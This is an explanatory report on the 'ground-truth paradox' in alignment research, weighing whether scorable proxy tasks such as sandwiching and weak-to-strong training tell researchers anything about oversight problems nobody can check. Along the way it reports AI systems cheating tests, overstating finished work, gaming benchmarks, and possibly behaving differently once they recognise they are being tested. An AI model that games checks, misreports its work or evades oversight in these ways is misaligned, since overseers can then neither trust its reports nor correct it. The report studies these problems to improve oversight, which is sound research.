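# The ground-truth paradox: testing solutions to alignment problems that give no feedback

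## Alignment problems that give no feedback, and the stand-ins built for them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of it works like other engineering, in that researchers train a model, measure how it behaves and change the training. Some alignment problems do not allow this, because nobody can tell whether the system's output is right. Researchers therefore test their methods on stand-in tasks that they can score. But a task they can score seems to lack the difficulty that it is supposed to reproduce. This objection has no settled name, and this report calls it the ground-truth paradox.

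In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky (2022) uses car safety as an example of the ordinary loop of trying, scoring and revising. Companies crash-test cars, which gives them a good though imperfect idea of what a real collision would do. Drivers then take the car out in light traffic, where they will probably notice a faulty steering wheel. If a defect still goes unnoticed, the worst outcome is usually a handful of accidents, followed by a recall and a better design.

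The loop depends on the score. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five properties that make a task easy to train an AI on: people agree on what a good solution is, and a checker can assess a solution in seconds, assess many at once, track quality closely, and rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Speed and volume make the loop faster, but engineers still learn from crash tests, which are slow and expensive. If people don't agree on what counts as good, or the check tracks quality badly, even a fast loop may not lead to better solutions. Karpathy says that skills nobody can verify have to come from generalisation, "fingers crossed", or from weaker means such as imitation.

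Wei also observes that checking a competition maths problem is trivial for someone who has the answer key. This remark blurs the difference between ground truth and an answer key. *Ground truth* is the correct answers, or a procedure that reliably produces them, used to score outputs. An *answer key* is ground truth that a particular person or system has at a particular time. For example, a long column of figures has a correct total before anyone adds it up, but nobody has an answer key until someone does the sum.

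Suppose a developer asks its best model to write the argument that the next model is safe to release. The argument is too long for any reviewer to read carefully, and it depends on points too subtle for any reviewer to check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), describes a plan roughly like this. The end product is an "overall safety assessment", a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

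The *target problem* is the real task of interest, which here is judging that argument. The *overseer* is the person or model that must judge it without an answer key. Ground truth exists, at least in the sense that the next model either is scheming or is not, but nobody knows which. Even knowing that would not fully settle whether the argument is sound, since a bad argument can reach a true conclusion. A *proxy task* is a stand-in that someone can score today, such as judging a short safety argument about a small model that specialists have already checked line by line. The *experimenter* runs the study and scores the overseer's judgments against the specialists' verdicts, which the overseer does not see.

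### Three reasons why feedback goes missing

Sometimes reviewers have the safety argument in front of them but cannot tell whether it holds. The alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrated this in 2022 with a medieval lord who watches an enemy run water through a heap of dung, then mix what comes out with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser warns the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets the enemy see from afar. The lord would need an enormous amount of background knowledge to work out which adviser is wrong, and hearing the two argue would not give him that knowledge. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) expects a similar problem once models act in ways that people no longer understand. Improving them would then feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

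In other cases the judges are competent, but the outcome that would settle the question comes too late or is too dangerous to observe. Wei gives the example of a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to verify. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a drug to a patient is a direct test, but a failure can kill the patient. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not match what happens in a body. Someone training an AI to make money can move gradually from safe to direct feedback, starting with a virtual trading wallet, then using a real one, then the valuation of a whole company, and learn something at each step. For alignment, the direct test is to release a superintelligence and see what it does, and if it is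 misaligned, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. Karnofsky adds that milder tests may not be an adequate substitute, because a system could behave well while people can modify it and differently once they can't.

There may also be no agreed standard of correctness. Wentworth borrows a case from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in which Bob wants help deciding whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Bob cannot find out by trial and error, partly because what he wants is itself in question. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, separates properties whose ground truth is human judgement, which are easy to verify, from properties whose ground truth lies in the world, which are hard to verify. Whether a joke amuses its reader is a matter of taste and easy to verify, since one can ask the reader. Asking Bob would not settle his question,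 because he might change his verdict after more thought, and nobody has fixed which verdict counts.

The safety argument can have all three problems at once. Reviewers cannot follow it, releasing the model would test it at unacceptable risk, and the reviewers may not agree on how much evidence is enough. These problems need different remedies, because helping an overseer reason does not supply a missing standard, and waiting for the outcome does not help when that outcome is a catastrophe. A stand-in that reproduces one problem may well lack the other two, so the discussion below treats them separately.

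Others would divide tasks into finer categories. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens, and a reader's comment on it asks for a separate category for tasks that can be verified, but only with a lot of time or money. That seems right, since feedback on those tasks is available to anyone willing to spend what it takes. The effort required can still distort measurements of AI ability. *Benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks contain too few tasks that are hard to evaluate, and so may overstate what models can do on long jobs. It proposes having engineers grade an AI's attempt at a job they have just finished themselves, when grading takes them the least effort.

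### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Much of this literature also uses the terms *crisp* and *fuzzy* for the two ends of a spectrum of tasks. Leike introduced the terms in 2024, and Bowkis and colleagues develop them. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

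Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down rules for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues put this task in that category, along with writing. They think models have become good at writing because people can supply a reliable training signal without being able to state the criteria. The difficulty lies with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is "systematically flawed".

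The word "systematically" matters because errors that reviewers share do not cancel out. If their errors were independent, a developer could reduce the overall error by hiring more reviewers. Training on the approval of reviewers who share errors makes things worse, since it leaves behind the mistakes they are least likely to catch. The word "flawed" implies that there is a correct answer to compare the judgement with. The definition therefore fits cases where the output is too difficult for the judges to assess reliably, but it fits less well where there is no agreed standard. Using "fuzzy" for both could cause a good deal of confusion.

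On this account, two parts of the safety argument are fuzzy in the hard way. One is deciding what the measurements mean. Researchers can't put a powerful model into a situation where it could do serious harm and count how often it does, so they measure other things, such as its honesty in tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over. The other is adding up the evidence. Ten papers might each give some reason to think that the next model is not scheming, and together they make a strong case if they are independent. But if all ten rest on one false assumption about how models work, they all fail, and a reviewer who treated them as independent will be far too confident, even though no single paper contains a mistake beyond its stated uncertainty.

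The worry about judgement has some support in the history of physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, with little evidence for it. The field recovered because Michelson and Morley could safely run an experiment in 1887 that went against the idea, and Einstein could offer a better theory in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues expect less correction in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, and give psychology as an example. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, ranks work within alignment in a similar way. Tasks where a number goes up are the easiest to evaluate, ordinary empirical science is harder, and conceptual work, which has to rely on "just thinking about it", is the hardest. He is fairly optimistic about the empirical part, since people have a good record of evaluating normal science.

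Current systems already show what happens as checking gets harder. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports, from one observer's experience, that they oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite firmer evidence from the developers' own documents. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lies about having completed the task in 29% of samples. The testers could measure these rates because they knew beforehand that no honest solution was possible, and nobody has a comparable rate for safety arguments that no one can check.

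### Whether the danger lies where iteration fails

In the 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth puts missing feedback at the centre of the alignment problem. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that process works for alignment, humanity probably survives even without much help from alignment researchers, because customers complain and engineers fix bugs in any case. Wentworth concludes that the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly those where this process fails, and that research should focus on them.

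Wentworth describes several other ways that testing can fail to reveal problems. In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. They fix some errors and silence others, and after a while nobody can see what is wrong. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, likewise fixes some of an AI's problems and hides others. Testing can also fail because the tester may not know what to look for. In another example, someone asks a model for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and publishes the plans, but never thinks to ask whether it can easily be turned into a bomb.

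A critic in the comments called the argument structurally invalid because it sets up a false dichotomy between "works" and "fails". Training on human ratings, for example, fixes some problems and hides others. If iteration can work better or worse, and survival requires it to work well enough, then a technique that improves it a little could make it good enough. Wentworth replied that such middle cases are too rare to matter, because it would be a strange accident if ordinary commercial iteration fell short by just the amount that a little extra research could make up. He granted that this was a substantive claim about how the possibilities are distributed. The critic's point about the logic therefore seems to stand, and the remaining disagreement is about likelihoods, on which neither side had much beyond analogy and intuition. Another commenter said that iteration may well find a solution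 eventually, but that an irreversible catastrophe limits the number of attempts, and nobody knows the limit.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers whether a developer could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in situations like those it trained on, and iterate carefully towards one that accepts correction everywhere. Its author calls the attempt unsatisfying and still regards building such a superintelligence as reckless. Leike is more hopeful. He argues that nobody has to align a superintelligence directly, only a model about as good as people at alignment research, and that people can still read and understand what such a model does. A reader replied that every long "crisp" task is full of small judgement calls, about what to plot or which pattern deserves attention, and that copies of one model will tend to get them wrong in the same way. If so, feedback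 could run short well before models become superhuman.

### Where the answers come from

On either view, researchers need tasks on which to test methods meant for cases without feedback. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike asks for real-world tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate directly but still have some kind of ground truth. Researchers have found four sources of that ground truth.

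The experimenter can know the correct answers and withhold them from the overseer. Sandwiching does this, with experts scoring an overseer who knows less than the model, and so does weak-to-strong training, where a stronger model learns from a weaker one's imperfect labels. The experimenter can also insert an error or a bad trait and check whether the overseer finds it. Some answers become known later, as with a forecast, or a research project whose results came out after the model's training data ended. Without correct answers, the experimenter can use a statistical substitute, such as the pattern of agreement among several judges, to estimate how often each judge is right.

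## The argument that a scorable task cannot be an unevaluable one

A developer who wants to help people judge a model's answers could train a second model to write critiques of each answer, or give the judges a chatbot to consult. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, used this choice in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a workshop talk dated February 2023, to explain why progress on overseeing AI is hard to measure. To find out which kind of help works better, he wanted the test tasks described above. They should be real so that the results are not about something invented for the test, and too hard to judge directly because otherwise nobody would need the help. They should also come with ground truth so that the developer can tell whether the help made the judgments more accurate.

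The demand for ground truth conflicts with the other two. A real task that is too hard for people to judge usually has no known correct answers, because people would have to supply them. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called this "the whole problem" and compared it to sorting outputs into two classes, such as true and false statements, without access to the correct labels. He said that this seems "a priori, impossible", and that it is hard to see how anyone would know they were making progress. He still thought progress was measurable, because researchers have other resources, including AI assistance and other tasks that they can supervise.

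One can spell out the worry as an argument in six steps:

1. Researchers can measure success on a task only if they score outputs against a standard that tracks correctness.
2. Whoever applies that standard to the proxy task can tell right outputs from wrong ones.
3. So the proxy task is evaluable.
4. Nobody can evaluate the target problem.
5. So the proxy task lacks the feature that makes the target problem hard.
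6. So success on the proxy task is no evidence about the target problem.

Leike rejects the conclusion. But the earlier steps look plausible, so anyone who rejects it should be able to say where the argument goes wrong. Steps 1 and 2 have exceptions, because statistical methods can substitute for an answer key and answers can arrive only after everyone has given a judgment. In most experiments on oversight, though, somebody has the answer key during scoring, so both steps hold.

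### From a difference to a lack of evidence

Even if steps 1 to 5 are true, step 6 does not follow. Step 5 only identifies a difference between the proxy and the target, and every test differs from the thing it stands in for. Car makers learn from crash-test dummies even though dummies cannot be hurt, and injuries are the reason collisions matter. The argument needs a further premise, roughly that a method's success where somebody has the answers is no guide to its success where nobody does.

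Whether that premise is true depends on how the method works. Suppose a team trains an overseer on specialists' verdicts about short safety arguments, then tests it on more short arguments. The overseer's accuracy may depend entirely on those verdicts, which nobody can supply for the long argument about the next model. In that case, the method succeeds because it has an answer key, and the premise looks right.

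Now suppose the overseer never learns the specialists' verdicts. It judges each safety argument by following a debate between two models and looking for contradictions, and the team uses the verdicts only to count how often the overseer was right. Without the verdicts, the overseer would make the same judgments, but the team couldn't score them. The premise is much weaker in this case. Long arguments may still differ from short ones in ways that matter, but tests in every field raise the question of whether a result carries over.

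### Evaluable by whom

The argument also relies on two senses of "evaluable". If step 3 means that somebody can judge the proxy task, then steps 3 and 4 can both be true, and the proxy does differ from the target, which nobody can judge. But it is not obvious that the overseer's job is hard because nobody can judge the target. An overseer who cannot follow a safety argument has a problem even if a specialist elsewhere can follow it.

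If step 3 instead means that this overseer can judge the proxy task with the means now available, it is false in any well-designed experiment, because the experimenter chose a task that the overseer cannot judge. Step 5 is then unsupported. The argument looks convincing only if one accepts step 3 in the first sense and then reads step 5 as a claim about the overseer.

One can define evaluability relative to a judge, the time they have and the resources they can use. A task is evaluable for a judge if, under those conditions, their verdicts match the ground truth often enough for the purpose at hand. On a proxy task, the experimenter, who has the answer key, can evaluate answers but the overseer cannot. On the target problem, neither the overseer nor anyone else can do so with the time and resources they can find before the decision is due.

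Researchers already build proxies by varying the terms of this relation. Bowkis and colleagues recommend varying the judge, using "relative" hard-to-supervise tasks that a domain expert can supervise easily and a non-expert cannot. Others limit the judge's time or resources. In one experiment that Leike described, people had only 45 seconds to judge each solution to a grade-school maths problem, because most adults could check it if they had long enough. In another, people had to decide whether a piece of code was faulty without running it or writing tests for it.

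Resources can also grow. In the 2023 talk, Leike sorted tasks into levels by the help people need to judge them. People can reliably judge level-one tasks by themselves. For level-two tasks, they need an AI assistant trained only on level-one tasks. For example, a person may be unable to find every bug in a large code base, but can confirm a bug once an assistant points to it. Level-three tasks require a level-two assistant, and so on. Leike said he did not know how anyone would tell which level a task is on. He also worried that a model might be better than its trainers at telling a task's level, and so learn that it can act freely on tasks above the level they can check.

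Two proxies can fit the same description in terms of E even though E fails for different reasons in each. Someone with 45 seconds for a maths problem will probably make careless slips, and different people will make different ones. Reviewers of a safety argument may all make the same mistake because they share a false assumption. A method that works well against hurried slips may do nothing about shared mistakes. Where there is no agreed standard of correctness, as with Bob's question about his vote, E is undefined because there is nothing to compare the verdicts with, and a proxy built by withholding answers cannot reproduce that problem.

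### What a flight simulator tests

A flight simulator has the same structure as these experiments. The instructor switches on a fault, such as a failing fuel pump, and the pilot has to identify it from the instruments without being told the answer. A pilot who keeps finding faults in the simulator is more likely to find them in the air, because the instruments give much the same information there and the instructor's knowledge would not have affected the diagnosis. The session is therefore clearly evidence about a real emergency, although the reasoning of steps 5 and 6 would rule it out because nobody has the answer on a real flight.

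But the instructor can only load faults that somebody has already thought of. If the aircraft has a design flaw that no engineer has imagined, no session will include it, and a perfect simulator record is very little evidence of whether anyone would discover it. The simulator tests the pilot, but not whether pilots, engineers and investigators together can find faults that none of them knows about.

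"Nobody can evaluate the target" covers two situations. The safety argument for the next model might contain a familiar kind of mistake that nobody has noticed in this document, such as treating ten papers as independent when they share an assumption. If an overseer reliably catches this mistake in arguments that specialists have already checked, that is some evidence it would catch it here too. The safety argument might also fail for a reason no specialist has conceived of. Proxy tasks scored by specialists give much less evidence about that, because the specialists would have marked an argument with the same mistake as correct. Step 6 is therefore false for familiar mistakes and fairly plausible for unfamiliar ones.

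The comparison also makes AI research look better off than it is, because airlines can check simulator results against real flights, and nobody can yet do the equivalent for the target problem.

### Scoring without an answer key

An experimenter might try to escape the argument by dropping the answer key. The task could then really be beyond everyone's ability, and people could score the outputs by how good they seem. This raises a different problem, which came up in the discussion of a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy.

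Cotra wanted researchers to practise on models that were already better than some people at some task. Her main example was getting health advice from the language model GPT-3, which had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies and could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit. By default, though, it wrote like a random internet user. Cotra asked how people with less health information than the model could get it to give the best advice it can, and how they could tell that it was doing so. She was interested in tasks with no automatic training signal, where people's demonstrations or ratings might limit the model's performance. She excluded tasks like the board game Go, where a program can work out who won and use that signal to train a superhuman player.

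One commenter expected any project of this kind to fail if it measured its success entirely by human feedback. The commenter thought the big problem was that people can't reliably evaluate outcomes, so a project that relies on their ratings will produce a model whose answers look good to them but aren't. For example, a model that gives reassuring but wrong health advice could get excellent scores from people who don't know any medicine. The scores are therefore misleading without an answer key, but if a key exists, somebody can evaluate the task.

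Cotra had suggested sandwiching as a way to get a trustworthy score. The less knowledgeable group trains the model, aiming to match the judgments that the more knowledgeable group would have made. She agreed with the commenter that training should involve neither the experts nor their data. This is a reasonable answer to the dilemma, because it uses the experts' knowledge to score the model but not to train it.

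The task is still hard despite this separation. A commenter in the same discussion compared it to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but neither has the other's knowledge. In sandwiching, they would have to produce a contract as good as one written by a business owner who is also an expert in contract law. The commenter wrote that people have faced this problem for centuries and still have no good solution in practice. Cotra accepted that progress might need new ideas, but thought attempts at sandwiching could help produce them.

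### The replies from MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commented on a draft of the proposal. Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic about alignment research, was more positive than Cotra had expected. He would have preferred that researchers find the medical knowledge inside GPT-3 and get the model to use it, rather than press the model from the outside to talk more about health. But he saw some value in sandwiching, because researchers could try to build a system that does not fool people who are easy to fool, and then ask people who are harder to fool whether it worked.

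Yudkowsky added the conditions that the researchers must not try too many times and the system must not be too capable. Each time a team scores several methods against the experts' answers and keeps the best one, information from the answer key influences the choice of method. After enough rounds, the team may have picked a method that suits this set of answers, even though no expert took part in training. A capable enough system could fool the experts as well, or work out that they will be checking and behave accordingly.

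They disagreed more about what happens once models surpass every expert. Cotra started by assuming that if techniques had helped less capable people match more capable ones, in several domains and at several levels of ability, they would have a good chance of continuing to work when models overtook the best humans. She saw no particular reason why they would stop working at that point, but Yudkowsky listed some possible ones. The experiments might have used a model too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or applied much less optimisation than a later system would. They might also have trained and tested the model in the same environment, whereas a powerful AI would change its environment by acting in it. He wanted researchers to state such "stability conditions" when they publish a result.

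His list is a better version of the missing premise than the one step 6 requires. It allows proxy results to count as evidence, as long as the experiment's conditions also hold in the target problem. It also makes the dispute easier to resolve, because researchers can test the effect of varying some of the conditions. For instance, they could apply more optimisation and check whether the experts still approve of the answers. They cannot safely vary all of the conditions, because one of them is that the model is too weak to manipulate the people testing it.

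Hubinger objected to the choice of task. He thought a team trying to get good medical advice from GPT-3 would do a lot of tuning specific to medicine, most of which would have little to do with alignment. He wanted people to work directly on getting models to say everything they know instead, which would also let them try more ideas more quickly. Cotra replied that a call for honest models might lead people to fix errors that humans can easily notice, when the interesting cases are those where the model knows more than its supervisors. Hubinger had not considered this and said he was now more convinced that the proposal was a good idea, though he still expected "a lot of useless product engineering". His worry is a practical reason to doubt some proxy results, because a team can raise its score with specialised work that is useless on any other task.

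### Whether nobody can evaluate the target

Step 4 is also open to challenge. Leike has long argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, including in alignment research. If so, someone may be able to evaluate much of the target problem. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, his December 2022 essay, makes his fullest case. It points out that sports fans can tell who is playing well without being able to play at that level, and that customers can compare phones without being able to build one. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems has solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

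The most relevant evidence is a peer review experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. Leike estimates that writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the top-rated papers 94% of the time. He considers this a very high rate of agreement for so little effort.

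The figures are less impressive than they look. If two committees each accepted a quarter of papers at random, they would still agree on 62.5% of them, because each would reject most papers. Committees that share a blind spot can also agree about a flawed paper and both be wrong. Leike grants part of this, claiming only that it is easier to judge whether a paper belongs at NeurIPS than to write one that does, and leaving open whether those papers advance human knowledge.

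He has another argument that does not depend on peer review. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. As he says in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, everybody would have to wait until they all had the same idea, which seems strange. This is a good reason to think that people can recognise at least some of each other's good ideas, but it is less clear that they can do so with ideas from an AI trained on their approval. One forum commenter suggested that reviewers may be more reliable on proposals by people trying to solve alignment than on proposals by a somewhat superhuman model optimising for the highest score.

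A critic of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another post by Leike, put this more strongly, arguing that selecting the proposals that look most promising to reviewers also selects proposals that fool them. The critic concluded that evaluation is not really easier than generation when the main problem is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimise for it. Someone replied that it is very unclear how big a problem this is for alignment research. That reply seems fair, because the size of the effect depends on how hard developers optimise and how often reviewers are wrong, and the critic estimated neither.

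Leike's essay names two situations in which evaluation may be much harder. In the first, whoever produced the work is trying to deceive the evaluator. For example, someone who controls only the randomness in a model's training can plant a hidden weakness in the model, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick would approve the code. In the second, the evaluator cannot use feedback from the real world. If a program might contain an attack, reviewers cannot run it to see what it does, and writing a new program could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in the old one.

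Both situations apply to the safety argument for the next model. Finding a flaw also differs from establishing that there is none. An assistant that finds a bug can show it to a person, who only has to check that one bug. If the assistant finds nothing, the person has nothing to check and does not know whether the code is safe or the assistant missed something. Leike's examples mostly involve judging something in plain view, but the conclusion that a model is safe depends on the absence of problems that may be hidden.

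Bowkis and colleagues have a different concern, that evaluators share errors, which could apply even if evaluation takes less effort than generation. Oversight methods that split a large task into smaller ones usually assume that a person can judge each piece correctly. But one piece might be to decide how much evidence an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model provides about whether the next model is scheming. Experts may well disagree about that, and splitting the question further may not help.

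They also expect AI researchers to make mistakes that human reviewers don't usually look for. An AI might give a file a name that tells the model being tested that it is in a test for scheming, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. That error is easy to understand once someone points it out, so it fits Leike's claim that evaluation is easier, but reviewers could still miss it every time. E in the relation above requires verdicts that are right often enough, and verdicts that are easy to reach may not be.

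AI models might serve as the missing judges. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, a post from November 2025, took it to say that nobody can test whether alignment techniques scale up until there are models smarter than people. The commenter replied that existing models are already fairly smart and very aligned, and can monitor the next generation. E might then hold for a model as judge where it fails for every human. But to show that it does, someone would have to know when the model's verdicts are right, and Redwood Research's observations of models overselling their work are a reason not to assume that E holds.

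Step 4 is therefore too broad. As Carlsmith's ranking of alignment work implies, people can probably evaluate much of the experimental part, but they still can't evaluate the judgments that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The paradox then applies mainly to those judgments.

### A study that chose measurable failures

If only part of alignment research is hard to evaluate, researchers can work on the rest, and some say this is why they chose their tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, reports on AI agents that try to train unwanted behaviour out of other models. It covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

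They give three reasons for choosing these failures. Public benchmarks already exist for many of them, so a team can measure success. Progress is limited by how much time human researchers have to propose methods, run experiments and check results. And automating this work is comparatively safe, because researchers can check a fix against a benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment. They contrast these failures with hard-to-supervise problems such as scalable oversight, which is helping people supervise systems they could not judge unaided. So they selected their tasks for the property that, according to step 5, separates a proxy from the target.

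For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and saw the score before trying again. On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

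A model that started at 0.4 and reached 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. This mean falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions, and nobody told them about an additional benchmark used to test whether the improvement carried over to something they had not worked on.

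The leading method beat the untrained model on the additional benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

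In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65%, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This comes closer to the target problem, because a weaker model was improving a stronger one. But the score came from an automated audit, in which models invent the scenarios and judge the responses, so it is only as good as the judge. The same is true of some of the public benchmarks, which grade free-form answers with a language model that is fallible, as a human grader would be.

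Chen and colleagues also found that the agents tried to raise their scores by cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these the agent retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier result, and in others it copied the format of a benchmark into its training data. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. The test for lost abilities was also fairly loose. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every method still passed because the test could reliably detect only larger drops.

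Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. One of their side experiments suggests why. When the agents worked on a single benchmark, their methods did not generalise, and the team could discover this because it had other tests for the same failure. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents would have no benchmark to work on for failures that are new, or that were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test.

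## Whether hiding the answers is the same as having none

Because Chen and colleagues had other tests for the same failure, they found out that some of their agents' methods did not generalise. Most experiments on oversight depend on a similar advantage, because the experimenter has answers that the overseer does not. Hiding the answers has roughly the same effect on the overseer's own judgments as having none. But the experimenter also makes decisions, such as which method to try next and when to stop training, and usually has the answers when making them.

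In Cotra's sandwiching, the overseers are people who know less than the model, and in weak-to-strong training the overseer is a smaller model. Both designs score the outcome against *held-out labels*, correct answers that the experimenter keeps from the overseer and the model during training.

### People with an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first sandwiching experiment. It describes the full design as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and experts then check whether they were right. In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. The goal is a technique that people could eventually use correctly "on the first attempt", without expert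 feedback.

In their own, simpler experiment, participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU is a collection of exam questions, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY contains questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the participants had five minutes. In terms of the relation E, the judges were limited by their knowledge on MMLU and by time on QuALITY.

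Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes, and then another 100 without it. The results below leave out one person from each group.

| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
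| People with the chatbot, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone, even though the chatbot was unreliable and the people could not easily check it. They learned to trust it on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option separately, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether it would contradict itself. On the stories, the most reliable method was to ask for a quotation and look for it in the text.

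However, the participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could tell which of their strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues point out that people facing real uncertainty get no such feedback, and that it removes one of the main difficulties, recognising when a method has become reliable enough to use. The feedback probably had little effect on the scores. Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work, although this comparison would partly miss anything people learned in their first few questions.

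Bowman and colleagues also needed the answer key to decide which two participants to remove. Without help, one person scored 84% on MMLU, where the others averaged 57%, and one scored 89% on QuALITY, where the others averaged 49%. Removing them was reasonable, because sandwiching needs overseers who know less than the model. On the target problem, a developer would want to find such people and keep them, but would have no scores to identify them.

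### Small models training large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a model. The team, then at OpenAI, worked in four steps:

1. Train a small model on the correct labels for half of a dataset.
2. Have it predict the labels for the other half. Some of these predictions are wrong.
3. Train a much larger model, the student, on those predictions.
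4. Train another copy of the larger model on the correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

The student could learn to reproduce the small model's mistakes, since its training rewards it for that. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better, because a large model has already learned a great deal from its initial training on text. If it can write complicated code, it probably has some grasp of whether code does what the user asked. The weak labels then only have to indicate what the task is.

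They measured success as the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's accuracy, "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on its predictions, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If weak is 60%, student is 72% and ceiling is 80%, the large model has gained 12 of a possible 20 points and the PGR is 0.6. A large model that copies the small model's predictions perfectly has a PGR of 0.

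On 22 standard language datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR ranged from close to zero to more than 40%, depending on the models. In reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, but none of the improvements tested worked on every kind of task.

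The poor result is especially important because this task is the closest of the three to actual alignment work, since developers use reward models to train assistants. Its answer key is also the weakest, because the "correct" labels are people's preferences between replies and the method is supposed to improve on human judgment.

The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with open models, using a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. The team also tried changing the loss function, filtering the data and retraining the student on its own corrected labels, but none of these helped consistently. Because the results varied so much between datasets, the team concluded that anyone relying on this kind of generalisation has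 to verify it against something more reliable than ordinary human supervision. That conclusion is sensible, but the target problem has nothing more reliable to check against.

Burns and colleagues concede two differences between their setup and the target problem. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they train on human text, so human errors may be easy for them to imitate. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, which is encouraging, but this may hold only because a small model's errors are hard for a large one to learn.

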